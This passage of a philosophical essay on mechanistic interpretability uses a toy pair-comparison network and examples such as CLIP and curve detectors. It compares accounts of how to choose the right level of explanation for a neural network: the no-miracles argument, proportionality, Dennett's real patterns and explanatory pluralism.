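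Their argument adapts the "no miracles" argument, which Hilary Putnam made famous as a defence of scientific realism. Realists hold that our best scientific theories are approximately true and that the things these theories describe exist. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, for example, and its success would be miraculous if relativity were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this reasoning twice:

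1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about inputs they have never received before.
2. This would be a miracle if their internal states corresponded to nothing in the world that produced the data.
3. So those states represent real structure, and the network contains an ur-explanation.
4. Suppose a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations.
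5. This would be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation.
6. So we have reason to believe that the explanation is approximately faithful.

They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but none of these steps establishes that. The first three support the claim that the network has some structure, and people might be able to describe that structure correctly in more than one way.

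A well-known weakness of the original argument is that a theory can succeed by getting relationships right while being wrong about the things it relates. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre, and an experiment confirmed this surprising prediction. Much of Fresnel's mathematics survived, but he thought that light waves travelled through a substance called the aether, which doesn't exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the aether as an example of something a proper mechanistic explanation can't mention. The weakness matters in interpretability because researchers often disagree about the things being related, such as which units carry a variable.

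Step 5 also assumes that a wrong explanation would rarely pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of readings of one tiny network that passed the usual tests. Some of those readings differ only in wording, but passing was clearly not rare. Jaburi was also on the team that got results supporting the coset account of group multiplication from a network to which that account couldn't apply.

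Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard, which requires accurate predictions at every layer. They acknowledge that the tests researchers run may provide much too little evidence. Their example of an explanation that might meet the standard is Neel Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition, the Clock procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that networks don't learn this procedure in practice. If they are right, even this example doesn't match its ur-explanation very closely, at least at the level where Clock and Pizza differ.

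In the pair-comparison network, the complete record of a calculation matches every activation exactly, so it would be the ur-explanation if matching were all that counted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider such a record trivial, so they must also require an ur-explanation to be compact. A description in terms of a and b is compact, but it doesn't specify which of the first two units is active. The pair-comparison algorithm is more compact and leaves out more. To choose between them, we have to decide how much detail to give up, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the best explanation depends on people's concepts and goals.

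They could answer that the explanations people give each other depend on goals but the ur-explanation doesn't. But then they need another way to decide how detailed the ur-explanation should be. Their definition also includes a distribution of inputs, so the pair-comparison network could have one ur-explanation for inputs of zeros and ones and another for all numbers.

A network produces exactly one result for any input and any fully specified intervention. A correct explanation has to agree with those results wherever it makes a claim about them. Explanations can therefore be right or wrong about the network even if none of them is ideal.

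### The level that fits the effect

The philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992) proposed choosing a level by looking at the effect we want to explain. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Yablo preferred to say that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet. According to the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), his reason was that the claim about scarlet is too specific, because it doesn't convey that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red. Yablo called the better cause more proportional to its effect. A cause can also be too general, as when we say that Sophie pecked because the target was coloured.

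The argument for choosing levels this way is that we explain an effect by citing what it depends on, so an explanation should include every detail that makes a difference to the effect and omit the rest. The right level is therefore the one whose distinctions are exactly those that matter to the effect.

In the pair-comparison network, "B1 = 0" is like red and the activations (1,0) are like scarlet. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the activations (0,1) would have led to the same answer. Proportionality therefore seems to favour the algorithm over the units if we want to explain why the network answered yes or no. But it favours the units a and b if we want to explain the exact output for arbitrary numbers, because the output can change when the size of a difference changes.

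Franklin-Hall argues that this doesn't work as a general method. In an earlier formulation by Woodward, each state of a proportional cause goes with a different state of the effect. A variable whose only values are scarlet and cyan meets this condition as well as "red or not red" does, because Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. A similar variable for the network allows the first two hidden units only the states (1,0) and (0,0). As long as the second pair is equal, these states lead to no and yes respectively, so the condition gives us no reason to prefer B1.

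One could also require the variable to cover every way of bringing about the effect. Franklin-Hall replies that this makes explanations far too general. Sophie might also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. The preferred cause would then be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation", which explains very little about why she pecked this time.

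Proportionality can identify what an answer depends on without identifying the steps that lead to it. In the pair-comparison network, B1 and B2 have four combinations of values but lead to only two answers, so strict proportionality favours a single variable that records whether exactly one pair is equal. That variable determines the answer, but it leaves out the two intermediate steps that made the algorithm an explanation of how the network works. When the inputs are zeros and ones, the parity of the number of ones would determine the answer just as well.

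Franklin-Hall traces the problem to the interventionist's permissive idea of a variable, which can be anything with at least two possible values. Interventionists therefore need a further rule for choosing among variables. The same problem arises if we allow unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms. Geiger and colleagues agree that restricting the maps would require something beyond a purely interventionist account.

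Woodward accepts the scarlet-and-cyan example and revises the condition to say that we should prefer explanations that display more of the dependencies that exist. The scarlet-and-cyan variable omits what happens with every other colour. Treating the long list of ways to make Sophie peck as one variable hides that its parts can vary separately. If we blindfold her, for instance, a red target no longer makes her peck, but tickling still does. Similarly, treating B1 and B2 as one variable hides that we can intervene on each separately.

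The revised condition gives a reason to keep both variables, but no longer gives the higher level priority. A complete table of which colours make Sophie peck shows as much as the word "red". Woodward acknowledges that proportionality permits the less detailed description but does not require it.

On Woodward's account, an explanation can justifiably leave out lower-level details if they are conditionally irrelevant to the effect being explained. This means that the details matter when considered alone, but changing them makes no difference once we hold certain higher-level variables fixed. The molecular details of a gas nearly meet this condition. If we fix the gas's temperature and other large-scale properties, changing the positions and momenta of its molecules makes almost no difference to its large-scale behaviour.

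We can test this exactly in the pair-comparison network. The next layer depends only on the sums a and b, so the output stays the same however we redistribute each sum between its two hidden units. The individual units are therefore always conditionally irrelevant given a and b. Given B1 and B2, they are irrelevant only in a smaller domain. For example, suppose both pairs are unequal and the first two units hold (1,0). Changing them to (0,1) leaves the answer at yes. Changing them to (200,0) keeps B1 at 0 under the original rule for reading it, but changes the answer to no.

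Woodward also values stability, which is how well a causal relationship would hold up if background conditions changed. Stability favours a and b over B1 and B2, because their formula also works for inputs other than zeros and ones. But the algorithm is still a legitimate explanation for anyone who needs only zeros and ones. Conditional irrelevance therefore justifies each description in its own domain, but gives no reason to prefer one where both apply.

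### Patterns that save effort

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested judging a description by how much it compresses the data. Data contain a pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing them piece by piece. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep reappearing in the same shape further along the grid. We can make predictions much faster by following gliders than by calculating the state of every cell at every step, though these predictions can fail if a glider runs into something. Dennett still considers gliders real, because describing the grid in terms of them captures a regularity that a list of cells doesn't make apparent.

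Compression gives us a good reason to prefer the pair-comparison algorithm when the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, but not when they are only zeros and ones. For zeros and ones, a list of all the network's answers takes sixteen bits, which is shorter than any ordinary statement of the algorithm. For whole numbers from 0 to 199, the list would take 1.6 billion bits, while the algorithm stays the same length. The rule that counts ones doesn't extend to this larger domain.

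The choice is less clear if we allow errors. Dennett accepted that two people can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there may be no further fact about which pattern is real. For random numbers between 0 and 1, "the network always answers yes" is shorter than the pair-comparison algorithm and has the same error rate. The formula in terms of a and b is longer but has no errors.

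Including interventions in the data helps rule out "always yes", because the first test of B1 changed the answer to no, as the pair-comparison algorithm predicts. But we still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. We also need to understand that description, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that zipping a file doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

### The level depends on the question

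In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook call a system opaque to people who don't know about the parts of it relevant to their goals, so the same network can be opaque to one person and not to another. They treat patterns in Dennett's sense as candidates for these relevant parts, and they think relatively abstract descriptions are often sufficient.

Kästner and Crook describe an image model, CLIP, that could mistake an apple for a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Pointing out that the label influenced the result doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers explained the mistake by finding neurons that respond to both images and text, and we can understand it without knowing every weight.

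Another of their examples is a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but Chris Olah and colleagues described it as a short sequence in which simple filters form lines, and lines and partial curves form curves. One of the team then set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow this sequence, and it responded to images much as the original did. This shows that the sequence is enough to produce the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original uses the same sequence, since two circuits can respond alike for different reasons. However, the researchers had also traced the original's connections.

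Williams and colleagues defend a general version of this view, called explanatory pluralism. They take a mechanistic explanation to describe how organized parts produce something. In biology, such parts usually contain mechanisms of their own. A neuroscientist may treat a neuron's firing as one simple step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both explanations are mechanistic, and the lower-level one is not more real. Which matters more depends on what the scientist wants to know. Angela Potochnik, whose work Geiger and colleagues cite, similarly argues that a phenomenon can belong to many causal patterns, and that people's interests determine which pattern explains it for them.

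On this view, the four descriptions of the pair-comparison network don't compete for priority, because they are useful for different questions.

| Question | Most useful description | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would swapping x1 and x2 change the answer? | Algorithm | No, because the order doesn't affect whether they are equal |
| Why does (1, 0, 0.001, 0) get a no? | Features | One distance is more than 199 times the other |
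| Which hidden units can we remove if the inputs are always 0 or 1? | Circuit | Units 3 and 4 of the second hidden layer |
| What happens if we round every weight to the nearest whole number? | Weights | The network always answers yes |

We could use the weights to answer all four questions, but we only need to know their exact values for the last one.

One worry is that if goals decide what counts as a good explanation, any explanation could count as faithful for someone. A company that wants customers to trust its model might find a false but reassuring explanation useful. Williams and colleagues invite this worry when they say we shouldn't judge decompositions by how well they match a network's "real" structure.

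Pluralists can reply that our purpose determines only which question we ask, and the answer still depends on the network. Someone may care only about whether the network compares x1 with x3, but that interest doesn't make the network's output change when we try to intervene on the supposed comparison. Williams and colleagues also require explanations to support prediction and intervention, which false explanations can fail to do. The rule that counts ones is false as a description of the network's steps, whatever anyone's purpose.

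This reply works once we have fully specified the question. But our purposes can also influence which maps we allow and how many errors we accept, and the network doesn't determine those choices. With sufficiently flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues could align an algorithm with language models that had learned nothing. Pluralists therefore need researchers to choose the maps, the domain and an acceptable error rate before testing an explanation. Otherwise researchers could adjust these choices until their preferred explanation passes.

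People also don't always know which questions to ask. Kästner and Crook note that ordinary reliability testing wouldn't have revealed CLIP's problem with labels. They argue that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, beyond explanations tailored to particular contexts. Someone who uses the pair-comparison network only on zeros and ones might remove units 3 and 4 of the second hidden layer to save computation, then get wrong answers when the inputs change. We could predict these errors from the weights, but not from the pair-comparison algorithm. Even if a higher-level explanation answers every question we have now, we may need a lower-level one when the inputs or our plans for the network change.
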